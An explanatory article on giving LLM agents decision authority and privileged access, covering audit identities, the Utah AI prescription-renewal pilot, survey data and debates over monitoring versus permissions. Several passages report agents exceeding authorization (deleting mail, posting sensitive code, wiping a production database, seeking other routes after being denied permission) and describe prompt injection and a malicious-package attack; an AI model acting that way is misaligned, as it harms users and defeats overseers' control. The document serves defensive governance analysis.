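# Giving Language-Model Products Decision-Making Authority and Privileged Access

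## What it means to give a language-model product authority and access

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs, and at first they did little more than return text, which a person could use or ignore. Companies and governments now also use LLMs to build products that pay refunds, reject job applications, change software and run databases. Employees used to make the decisions in this work and hold the passwords and keys to the systems involved. Depending on the job, the organization now gives the product that authority, that access, or both.

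### From predicting text to taking actions

A language model outputs text, so it can send an e-mail or delete a file only if another program acts on that text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools that let it act on systems.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop through which a model uses tools. The program around the model, which the paper calls the host, places descriptions of the available tools in the model's input. The model then outputs a structured call, a short text in a fixed format that names one tool and supplies the details the tool needs. The host executes the call and adds the result to the model's input. The model then outputs either another call or a final answer.

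Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a parcel never came. The model's first output might be a call that looks up the order. The host queries the shop's database and returns the record, which shows a delivery on 3 May. The next call might go to the carrier's tracking service, and the one after that might issue a refund. Nobody at the shop wrote this sequence in advance. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (a standards body for online login), distinguishes agents, which act on choices the model makes as it runs, from ordinary programs, which follow rules that developers fixed beforehand. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that an agent may fetch tools and data for the model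 repeatedly within one task.

The tools can do almost anything that software can do, such as query a database, run commands or browse the web. Many developers connect them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions. The count doesn't show how many of those tools are used. The host executes the tool calls with whatever credentials its operators have given it. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof that the holder may act. A more capable model may use its tools better, but only the tools and credentials determine which systems it can reach.

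### Deciding a matter and reaching a system

Decision authority is the power to settle a matter, such as a refund or a job application, without a person deciding it. Privileged access is the technical ability to read, change or delete things that ordinary users cannot. The two are worth separating because a product can have either without the other, but researchers often use one word for both. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines authority as the power to perform operations or make binding decisions over protected resources.

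A product that reads job applications and rejects the weaker ones needs only to read applicants' files and set one field to "declined". It cannot access the payroll or delete a record, and a technician who reviewed its permissions would find little to worry about. Yet applicants lose their chance at a job without anyone having looked at their applications. An assistant that helps an engineer find out why a database has become slow, on the other hand, only reports a cause, and the engineer decides what to do about it. But if the engineer runs it with an administrator's credential for the production system (the live system that customers use), a single wrong command can erase customer records, even though nobody gave the assistant any decisions to make.

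Decision-making authority and privileged access tend to produce different errors. A bad decision, such as a wrongful refusal, affects the person it concerns and may go unnoticed because each refusal looks plausible on its own. A right of appeal helps with such errors. People usually notice a bad command on a live system, which can affect every customer at once and is easier to recover from with a backup. An agent that both judges refund claims and sends the money has both authority and access, so it needs both kinds of remedy.

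Chen and colleagues use the example of a bank to show how an organization can rearrange this power without adding to it. In their simplest version, a case handler has no access to payments, so the system cannot compensate a client. If the bank gives the handler direct access, the handler can compensate the client alone. If the bank instead lets the handler only request a payment, which a separate reviewer must approve, the client can still get the money, but only if the handler and the reviewer act together. Each of them may be a person or a language model.

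### The steps of authority

The amount of authority that an organization hands over rises by steps. For a refund claim they look like this:

1. Advising: the product tells a clerk what the refund policy provides and whether the customer seems to qualify. The clerk decides and does the rest.
2. Drafting: the product fills in the refund form and writes the reply. The clerk corrects both and submits them.
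3. Acting after approval: the product prepares the refund and pays it once the clerk has clicked "approve".
4. Acting with later review: the product pays at once. A clerk goes through the refunds afterwards, or through a sample of them, and reverses mistakes.
5. Acting alone: the product pays, and nobody looks at a refund unless someone complains.

Formally, the product first has decision authority at the step where it acts and a person reviews the action later, because from that step on the refund stands unless someone objects. One product can be at several steps at once, for instance if it pays small refunds on its own and only advises on large ones.

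Autonomy scales are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. For agents, it adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng and colleagues, which names each level after the user's role. An operator directs every action, a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and a consultant supplies expertise and preferences while the agent leads. An approver is contacted only when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or meets a condition the user set in advance. An observer has an activity log and an emergency off switch.

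These levels match the five steps only loosely. At the approver level, an agent still takes most actions without asking, so it falls between acting after approval and acting with later review. At the observer level, the match depends largely on whether anyone reads the log and whether the action can be undone. If a clerk discovers a wrong payment that the company cannot recall, the review has no effect, so for irreversible actions later review is close to no review. The meaning of "agent" also varies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, one of which reserves the word for its top level, full autonomy. The paper also notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

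Some products offer the steps as a setting. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has three options: ask the user for approval, let a second language model approve, or full access. Chen and colleagues listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a credentials file, and worked out who has to take part in each. With either kind of approval switched on, Codex could reach 597 outcomes, 318 of them (53%) alone and the other 279 only with the user or the reviewing model. With full access it could reach all 599 alone. Full access therefore hardly changes what Codex can do, and mainly removes the need for a second participant.

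A setting's name can also mislead. OpenCode, another programming agent, has a "Plan" mode that restricts its ordinary file-editing tool but still lets it edit files through the command line. Chen and colleagues found that this mode could reach the same 537 outcomes as the "Build" mode, all without involving the user. Their figures describe what each setting makes possible, based on a list they compiled, and don't measure how often agents take such actions.

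### Whose name the agent acts under

An agent needs an account or credential to reach a system, and organizations supply one in three main ways. The choice determines what the agent can reach and what the organization can later prove from the audit record (the log of who did what).

The quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use a person's own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes this as a practice that has quickly become common, both where people hand over their passwords and where agents run on a person's own computer under that person's account. The agent can then do anything the person can do, however small its task. The log shows the person's name, and South observes that services often record an agent's actions on a user's behalf exactly as they record the user's own. If a file disappears, neither the user nor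 the employer can show which of the two, user or agent, deleted it. The arrangement therefore lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, the assurance that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it afterwards. According to NIST, this assurance matters most in areas such as financial transactions and the sharing of health records.

A company can instead run the agent under a service account, which is an account for a program, such as one that makes nightly backups. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), developers usually create long-lived credentials for these accounts and embed them in configuration files, and nobody reviews the permissions afterwards. This is bad practice even for a backup program, which does the same thing every night, but it is worse for an agent, which chooses its actions from inputs the developer never saw. Microsoft advises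 against using traditional service principals, its term for program identities, for AI agents because it designed them for static, predictable work.

The log of a shared service account contains the account's name but may not show who or what used it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) warns that shared accounts obscure whether a human, a system or an agent acted. Companies can partly fix this with a gateway, a checkpoint between agents and company systems, like the one described in *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026). When a person starts a task, that gateway makes them log in and checks that they may use the service account before forwarding the request, so the record includes both the person's name and the account's. Without the permission check, users could get the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves,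 a form of the confused-deputy problem. When an automated job starts the task, the gateway has no person to record.

The remaining option is to give the agent its own identity, with its own identifier and permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI separates the agent's own rights from those it exercises on someone's behalf, and wants the credential to name both parties. A log can then show who authorized an action and which agent performed it. Outsiders may need this information as much as the employer does, so *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls for credentials that let a third party verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which human the agent acts for, and that the agent has permission for the specific action. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes that the credential also include the task, a budget and an expiry time.

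Some products give an agent its own identity, but that alone does not make the agent easy to find in the log. In Microsoft's Entra system, an autonomous agent obtains credentials in its own name, and an agent that a user calls interactively obtains them on the user's behalf. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, the audit logs do not by default distinguish agent identities from other types, and operations that agents initiate appear as those of service principals. An investigator would have to know which entries belong to agents, and many organizations seem to lack that knowledge. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026) reports that 68% of respondents to a survey, which the security vendor Aembit helped to produce, could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's.

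### Why permission and authorization come apart

In software, an administrator sets permissions by listing the operations each role may perform, and the system allows or refuses each request accordingly. Authorization is what the person or organization in charge has allowed the agent to do, which may be less than its credentials permit. In ordinary software the difference is usually small, because a click on "delete" is, as South puts it, a clear and auditable grant of intent. An agent, however, has to work out what the user has allowed, mostly from sentences and sometimes from a forwarded e-mail thread or a scanned invoice with a spoken instruction.

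*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between what an agent can do and what it is authorized to do. In one case, a woman asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional e-mails before returning the list. Its access to the mail system allowed all of this. In another case, a programmer asks an agent to diagnose an error and consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code from the programmer's account, then reports the correct fix. It has completed the task but has also taken an out-of-authorization action, meaning one that it was able to take but had not been given authority for.

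Zhang and colleagues consider the inbox case a failure even though the woman lost nothing she wanted. They borrow from the law of agency, which requires someone acting for another person to stay within the scope that person has set, whether or not exceeding it causes harm. Their judgment also makes practical sense, because the agent treated "suggest" as "do", and whether that caused harm depended on which messages happened to be in the inbox.

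One safeguard is to make the permissions as narrow as the instruction. Read-only access would have prevented the deletions. Narrowing permissions is harder when the user states a goal and lets the agent choose the means, which is much of an agent's appeal. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. The assistant can process the records on the company's own machines or pass them to an outside service. Either would produce the report, but the second discloses the records to the service, and permission to read a document does not include permission to transmit it. Authorization can also end partway through a task, for instance if someone withdraws approval while the finished message is waiting to be sent.

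Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to apply least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. An administrator who wants the agent to finish its work has a reason to grant enough access for any approach it might take. Any further limits on the agent then have to come from the wording of its instructions.

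The model also receives text other than that wording. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may inform an agent's action from a source that may authorize it. A staff directory, for example, can supply the recipient's address but cannot authorize sending the report to anyone else. The model receives both the instruction and the directory entry as text, so it can mistake one for the other. Outsiders can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, to make it follow their instructions. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, because the agent in effect carries out the outsider's instructions with its user's authority.

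## How far decisions and access have been handed over

Most IT and security professionals surveyed in 2026 work for organizations that use agents, and many of those agents can access live systems. Fewer organizations let a product make final decisions without human involvement. The number is hard to estimate because survey answers often combine current use with plans, and announcements tend to describe what a product may do later.

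The contract or permission settings behind a deployment are the best evidence of how much authority has been handed over, since they determine what the product may do alone. Shops, banks and employers rarely publish them. Utah has published its agreement with a company whose product renews prescriptions, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how authority is meant to pass from doctors to the product.

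### Prescription renewals in Utah

US state and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. In 2024 Utah set up an office that can temporarily suspend such rules for a single company so that the state can test an AI product in use. The office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a telehealth company, in October 2025. In January 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* presented the project as a test of "autonomous AI". Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* opened by describing renewals "without physician involvement" and mentioned only further down that doctors would check the first ones.

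As far as published reports show, the product has not yet renewed prescriptions on its own. In April 2026, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) stated that a licensed physician approved every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in July, described the same arrangement and said the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. In October, the Hungarian news site Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor still approved each renewal, but Origo is far from the events and its account needs confirmation. The 12-month agreement was due to end later in October, and Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year.

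The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, describes how Doctronic's system handles a prescription renewal. The patient verifies their identity through an outside service and uploads a photo of the old prescription label or the pill bottle. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and checks Surescripts, a national prescription database, for more recent records. It then asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and laboratory tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If everything fits, it prepares a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex, or if Surescripts shows a different dose, it passes the request to a doctor.

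Utah's AI system may renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*. It may not start or change a treatment, or renew a controlled substance.

Doctors' involvement is to shrink in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it. On the scale of authority, the product acts after approval.
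2. For the next 1,000 patients, the renewal goes out at once and a doctor reviews it afterwards. The product now has decision authority. A doctor who finds a mistake can call the patient, but the patient may already have taken the drug.
3. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. For the other 90–95% the product in effect acts alone, unless a patient or pharmacist asks for a doctor.

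The signed agreement sets the first threshold as a number of patients. Becker's Hospital Review reported it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would probably keep doctors involved for longer. Doctronic must also show consistent safety in one phase before the next can begin, according to the Division's letter.

Even in the first phase, the system makes one decision alone, which is to reject a request when it cannot identify the patient or read the label. It then gives an e-mail address for technical support. Under the agreement, these cases do not go to a doctor, although patients may ask for one at any point. Someone with a damaged label could therefore go without a renewal that a doctor would have granted.

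### The early results and the dispute over them

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes the results the state published for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, first for the other 9%. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious.

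The 9% matters most for the later phases. It amounts to about 6.5% of all requests (9% of 72%). In the second phase, such a renewal would reach the pharmacy before any doctor had asked for the missing information. Many of these renewals may well have been harmless. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements reported by then and classed none above "minor-to-moderate risk".

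The doctors whose reviews produced these figures worked for Doctronic, so they had an interest in the results. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* also notes the small number of cases and reports that the state has started an independent review. According to the status page, outside testers who tried to mislead the system found potential weaknesses. The state's office concluded that the safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely.

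In a letter of 20 April 2026, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot agreement only afterwards. The board asked the state to suspend the program, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about dose, side effects and interactions. The state refused the next day because a physician was reviewing every refill. That is a good reason during the first phase, but the second and third phases remove this review.

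A pilot can also expand outside its phases. Michelle Mello, a health-policy scholar at Stanford cited by TechTarget, warns that vendors may change a product significantly after a customer has accepted it, with less scrutiny than it received at the start. Under the Utah agreement, the office's director can amend Doctronic's proposal in writing after consulting the Division. The only reported change to the drug list so far has narrowed it. The state dropped two drugs after the criticism, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

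Doctronic's system would have much more authority than access. It can query a prescription database and send a renewal, but the procedure in the agreement does not include the patient's existing medical record, so the system depends on the patient to mention, for example, a new kidney problem. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the state should make access to that record a condition of the pilot. The extra access might make the decisions safer, although least privilege normally counts against giving a product more data. It would also expose more of the patient's history if something went wrong.

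### From renewals to first prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more health pilots, which the law firm Holland & Knight describes in *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). In all three, clinicians review the product's work at first, and the state can allow less review later. The table compares the three pilots with Doctronic, using details from Holland & Knight, HealthDay and the Doctronic agreement.

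| Product | What it prepares or decides | Review at the start | Review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals of existing prescriptions | Before issue, for 250 patients | After issue for 1,000 patients, then 5–10% a month |
| August AI | Refills of existing prescriptions for stable adults | Before the refill reaches the patient | After issue, once regulators agree in writing |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions for eight acne medicines applied to the skin | Before issue, for 100 patients | Weekly after issue for 400 patients, then at least 10% a month |
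| Expect Fitness | Diagnosis codes and home exercise plans for pelvic-floor conditions | By physical therapists | Less review, once regulators agree in writing |

Nolla's product makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's. Doctronic's renews a treatment that a clinician chose, whereas Nolla's itself chooses the treatment, using photographs of the patient's face and the medical history. The possible harm from Nolla's product is smaller, however. According to HealthDay, Nolla's chief executive told the *Los Angeles Times* that the most likely side effects of the creams and gels are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners and heart medicines, where a mistake can be serious. A product's step on the scale of authority is therefore a poor guide to its risk unless one also knows what it decides.

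Prescriptions in both projects carry a clinician's name. HealthDay reports that Nolla's do, although no person writes them. In Doctronic's case, the state agreed not to pursue a provider just for being the named prescriber of a renewal that the system authorized. In the later phases, a person's name will appear on a decision that no person made beforehand. Doctronic must tell pharmacists clearly that a renewal came from an AI system.

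Utah's press release suggested a product acting alone, but its contract initially required a doctor's approval, which is two steps less authority. Announcements from other fields can mislead in the same way. A shop whose assistant "handles" refunds may let it pay them, or may have a clerk confirm each one. A bank's product might block a suspicious payment or only flag it. A hiring product might reject applicants or only rank them, though a low ranking has much the same effect as a rejection if the recruiter reads only the top fifty. A government office may let a product decide benefit claims, or may have it assemble the file for an official. Without seeing the contract or the settings, an outsider usually cannot tell how much authority the product has.

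### Changes to live software

In software operations, a colleague traditionally reviews a change before it goes into the production system. If a company lets an agent release changes once automated tests have passed, no person decides whether customers receive them.

The technology publication VentureBeat surveyed its readers in July and August 2026 about letting AI agents make production changes. The share of respondents who allowed some of these changes on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% to 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). Both percentages exclude respondents whose organizations do not deploy autonomous agents.

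The 56% includes both respondents who already allowed such changes and those who planned to. In August, 32% of respondents at agent-deploying organizations said they already allowed them, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Another 24% were building towards it, and 42% expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future. Among all 140 August respondents, including those without autonomous agents, 27% (about 38 people) already allowed unreviewed changes. This is evidence that the practice exists outside demonstrations, but it is a poor guide to how common the practice is among companies in general, because respondents chose to take part.

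The two surveys, taken a month apart, cannot establish a trend. VentureBeat drew each from a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members, so the results don't show whether any company changed its position. About 118 of the August respondents worked for organizations that deploy agents. Even in a random sample of that size, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

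VentureBeat noted that final purchasing decision-makers made up 53% of respondents in August, compared with 44% in July. Among those at agent-deploying organizations, the share allowing or preparing for unreviewed changes fell from 88% to 61%. The larger proportion of decision-makers in August cannot explain the overall fall, because they favored the practice more than other respondents did in both months and so should have raised the overall figure.

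Other differences between the groups might explain the different answers about production changes. In the same two surveys, use of OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Companies rarely adopt a tool that fast, so at least part of the rise seems more likely to come from a change in who answered, which could have affected the answers about production changes too. VentureBeat also found a statistically significant rise, from 20% to 42%, in the share who expected to keep human review. This kind of significance test accounts for chance in drawing a sample, but not for differences in who volunteers.

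The fall is still a reason to doubt that companies are moving steadily towards unreviewed releases. Some have had failures that would make them cautious. Among August respondents whose organizations test agents or other LLM features before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw. VentureBeat did not establish whether such failures had changed any company's policy.

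### What agents can reach

Access seems to have spread further than the authority to decide. The most complete figures come from a Cloud Security Alliance survey on distinguishing agents' actions from people's, conducted online in January 2026 with 228 IT and security professionals (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells access controls for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, while the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

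Only 18% of respondents said their organizations used no agents. Respondents most often reported agents that automate tasks (67%), while 50% reported agents that help write code and 41% reported agents for infrastructure or IT operations. Agents interacted with internal applications at 56% of organizations, with cloud infrastructure at 44% and with the systems that build and release software at 35%. The figures don't show how much agents could do in these systems, because "interact" can mean anything from reading a log to deleting a server.

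The answers are also somewhat rough. Only 15% said they did not use agents in production, but 18% said they had no agents at all. Unless the production question went only to organizations with agents, a few respondents must have misread one of the two questions.

Many of the agents act under an identity that isn't their own. Respondents could choose several answers, and 43% said that agents typically act through a shared or generic service account, 31% under a person's identity and 36% under an identity of their own. Asked what typically determines an agent's access, only 18% of respondents to Baron's survey named the agent's own permissions. Another 23% named the permissions of the person making the request, in which case the same agent can have more access when a senior administrator uses it than when a trainee does.

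Two of the survey's headline results need careful reading. The 68% who could not clearly tell agents' actions from people's includes everyone who gave any answer other than "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed at least somewhat that they could trace an agent's action back to its context or to whoever started it. The 74% who agreed that agents often receive more access than they need combines the 53% who agreed "somewhat" with the 21% who agreed "strongly". Respondents were judging a general statement, and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. Nobody compared the agents' permissions with their tasks, so the 74% measures concern among professionals rather than the amount of excess access.

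Okta, which also sells identity products, asked more senior people similar questions. Its *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) covers 306 chief information security officers and other security executives in six countries, with a third in the United Kingdom and a quarter in Japan. In the data, finalized in June 2026, 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organization, 46% that they could centrally control what agents access, and 45% that they could authorize what individual agents do.

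Okta's results look better than the Alliance's partly because Okta counted everyone who agreed, whereas to get its 68% the Alliance counted only the top answer as success. If Okta had counted only those who strongly agreed, each of its three figures would have been below 30%.

Okta found that 21% of organizations govern agents' access through shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions, compared with the Alliance's 43% for shared accounts. Okta asked how organizations manage agents, while the Alliance asked which identities agents typically use, so a company with one shared account among many well-managed ones might appear only in the Alliance's figure. The results suggest that the practice is common, but they don't give a reliable rate for companies in general.

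Baron's report also covers how organizations handle high-impact or sensitive actions by agents. Policy restrictions were the most common control, at 59%, while 53% reported human approval or review and 39% chose logging and monitoring after the action only. Some respondents evidently chose more than one answer, perhaps because they run several agents under different rules. Even so, a sizeable minority of these organizations appear to have agents that can take a sensitive action before anyone reviews it.

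## Three views on how much authority to grant

People who work with the same agents disagree about how much authority to give them. Some would let an agent act while they monitor it. Others want the surrounding systems to block harmful actions, so that less depends on monitoring. Still others would leave consequential decisions to people, however well the agent performs.

At the shop whose agent handles refunds, a manager who favors monitoring would let the agent pay refunds of up to $50 immediately, have a clerk check a sample each week, and raise the limit to $200 after a few good months. A manager who puts permissions first would have the payment system reject any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to a card other than the one used for the order. A manager who wants people to decide would let the agent pay refunds in clear cases, but send every large refund and every claim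 the agent would refuse to a clerk.

A shop could use all of these safeguards at once, so the disagreement is mostly about which to rely on when they conflict or cost too much to combine. Supporters of all three views accept that the freedom that makes a product useful also reduces people's control over it. As *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) points out, a driverless taxi would be of little use if the passenger had to specify every action on the way, and it may have to avoid an accident with no time to consult anyone.

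### Grant authority and monitor its use

Anthropic, which develops Claude, has made the most detailed case for monitoring. Its paper *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users.

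The researchers took this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching the work. They held that oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters". They advised against laws that make people approve every action, because they expected such laws to add friction without necessarily adding safety.

In August 2026, Anthropic replaced approval prompts with an automated check by default for individual and team subscribers (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The check examines each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

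Anthropic argues that approval prompts protected users less than they seemed to. Users approved 97% of them. In a study Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers worked on code while a vendor replaced one prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught six commands that the check let through, so using both would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

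The testers worked in a practice environment with no data of their own to lose, so an engineer in charge of a live database might well be more careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. But to match the check, engineers would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

Amazon gives a similar reason for limiting human approval. In The Register's *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, says that when people approve agents' actions over and over, "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He would use human approval only where a company absolutely needs it.

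Waiting for approval can also defeat the purpose of using an agent. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. With approval prompts, the agent would probably have spent most of the night waiting for him.

A short calculation shows how far this reasoning goes. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that a reviewer catches, *L* the loss from one harmful action, and *t* the cost of the reviewer's time. Asking for approval pays when

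*p* × *c* × *L* > *t*

Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful action costs $10,000, and reviewers catch 13.6% of them, as the testers did. Each approval then prevents about 14 cents of expected loss, roughly the cost of five seconds of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Most actions in a programming session could do far less damage, so approving them one by one wastes time. If a mistake would cost $1 million, however, the same approval is worth almost $14. The argument therefore supports dropping approval for routine actions but not for rare, expensive ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

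Monitoring works only if someone notices a mistake in time to undo it. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. But Claude classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering. Anthropic acknowledges that software is comparatively easy to test and checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

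Loosening the limits with experience also works only if future cases resemble past ones. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, doctors are to review fewer renewals as the patient count rises. Even if they found no serious errors among the first 250 patients, the true serious-error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at a 95% confidence level. The early record would be even less informative about a new version of the model or a different group of patients.

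Brandwine attributes careless approval to "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal (The Next Web, *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*). A company that widens an agent's authority because nothing has gone wrong yet may be making the same mistake. The case for monitoring would be much weaker if serious errors were usually discovered too late to reverse, or became more common as companies loosened the limits.

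### Put permissions first

Jer Crane is the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post from April 2026, he described how a programming agent deleted his company's production database and backups. The company has since recovered the data, as Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

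ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports Crane's conclusion that system prompts, the standing instructions developers place in a model's input, are "advisory, not enforcing". A model may follow such an instruction thousands of times and then break it. Crane therefore wants limits enforced in the services that agents connect to, including the gateway that receives requests, the system that issues credentials, and the code that carries out deletions. For example, a credential that lacks permission to delete a database prevents the agent from deleting it, whatever the model outputs.

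Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* likewise attributes the loss partly to the decision to give the agent production access. On this view, an unreliable agent, like an inexperienced employee, is acceptable as long as its mistakes cannot affect anything important.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the automated check is better than constant approval prompts, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection than about accidents. Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts in an outside evaluation succeeded against its newest models with the check switched on, but Willison wants more independent confirmation.

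Willison gives an example of an attack that he doubts any such check could stop. An agent downloads a package, a bundle of code that other programmers have published, and reads its instructions for running the tests. The instructions call for first fetching some model files with a second package, which is malicious and sends out all the data it can find. Because the command looks like ordinary preparation, a check may not flag it. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so that a malicious package would have no secrets to steal.

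In the calculation above, permissions reduce the possible loss before the agent starts, so less depends on the model's judgment or the reviewer's attention. This works only where software can distinguish a harmful action from a useful one, for example by the amount, recipient or database involved. A payment system can reject a $5,000 refund on a $50 order, but it can't detect that the agent has wrongly refused a customer, because right and wrong refusals look the same in its records. This leaves a large gap in the argument for permissions when a product's main power is to make decisions about people.

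Permissions also have to cover every route to the harmful result. Brandwine describes agents that, when asked to upgrade a database, fixate on deleting and recreating it. He says that telling such an agent it lacks permission doesn't help, because it looks for another way to do the same thing. Amazon got much better results by explaining to the agent that the action would disrupt the production system and instructing it not to cause disruption. An explanation doesn't enforce anything, so Crane's distinction still holds. But if Brandwine is right, good instructions reduce how often an agent looks for gaps in its permissions, and a company that neglects its instructions makes its permissions harder to get right.

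The claim that most failures are access-control failures needs a stricter test than it usually gets. After almost any accident, someone can name a restriction that would have prevented it, so the test should be whether the organization could have set that restriction beforehand and still had the agent do its job. Crane's explanation is convincing if PocketOS's agent never needed to delete a database. But if many other serious failures involved access that the agents did need, narrower permissions would not have been enough.

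### Keep consequential decisions with people

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that the risk to people grows as they give up more control. They rank systems by how far the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the program only processes or displays the model's text. At the second, the model chooses between branches that a programmer wrote; at the third, it selects a tool and its inputs; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, the model writes new code and runs it.

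To assess these levels, the researchers collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies, news reports and earlier research. They sorted the benefits and harms under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how each might change with autonomy. They concluded that autonomy especially magnifies the risks to safety, security and privacy.

Part of their reasoning is that individually safe steps can combine into something harmful, so people cannot foresee every danger by examining each step alone. Control over code matters for a related reason. If developers decide what code an agent can run, they can, for instance, block its communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs its own code could create a breach that no developer anticipated.

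The paper identifies ways harm could happen but doesn't measure how often it does. Showing that risk rises with autonomy also isn't enough to support its conclusion, because the benefits may rise faster. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy, yet list benefits that can grow with autonomy, including efficiency and more help for users. Both statements can be true only if semi-autonomous systems, which the researchers accept, already provide nearly all the benefit. A developer who wants an agent to work overnight would probably disagree that they do.

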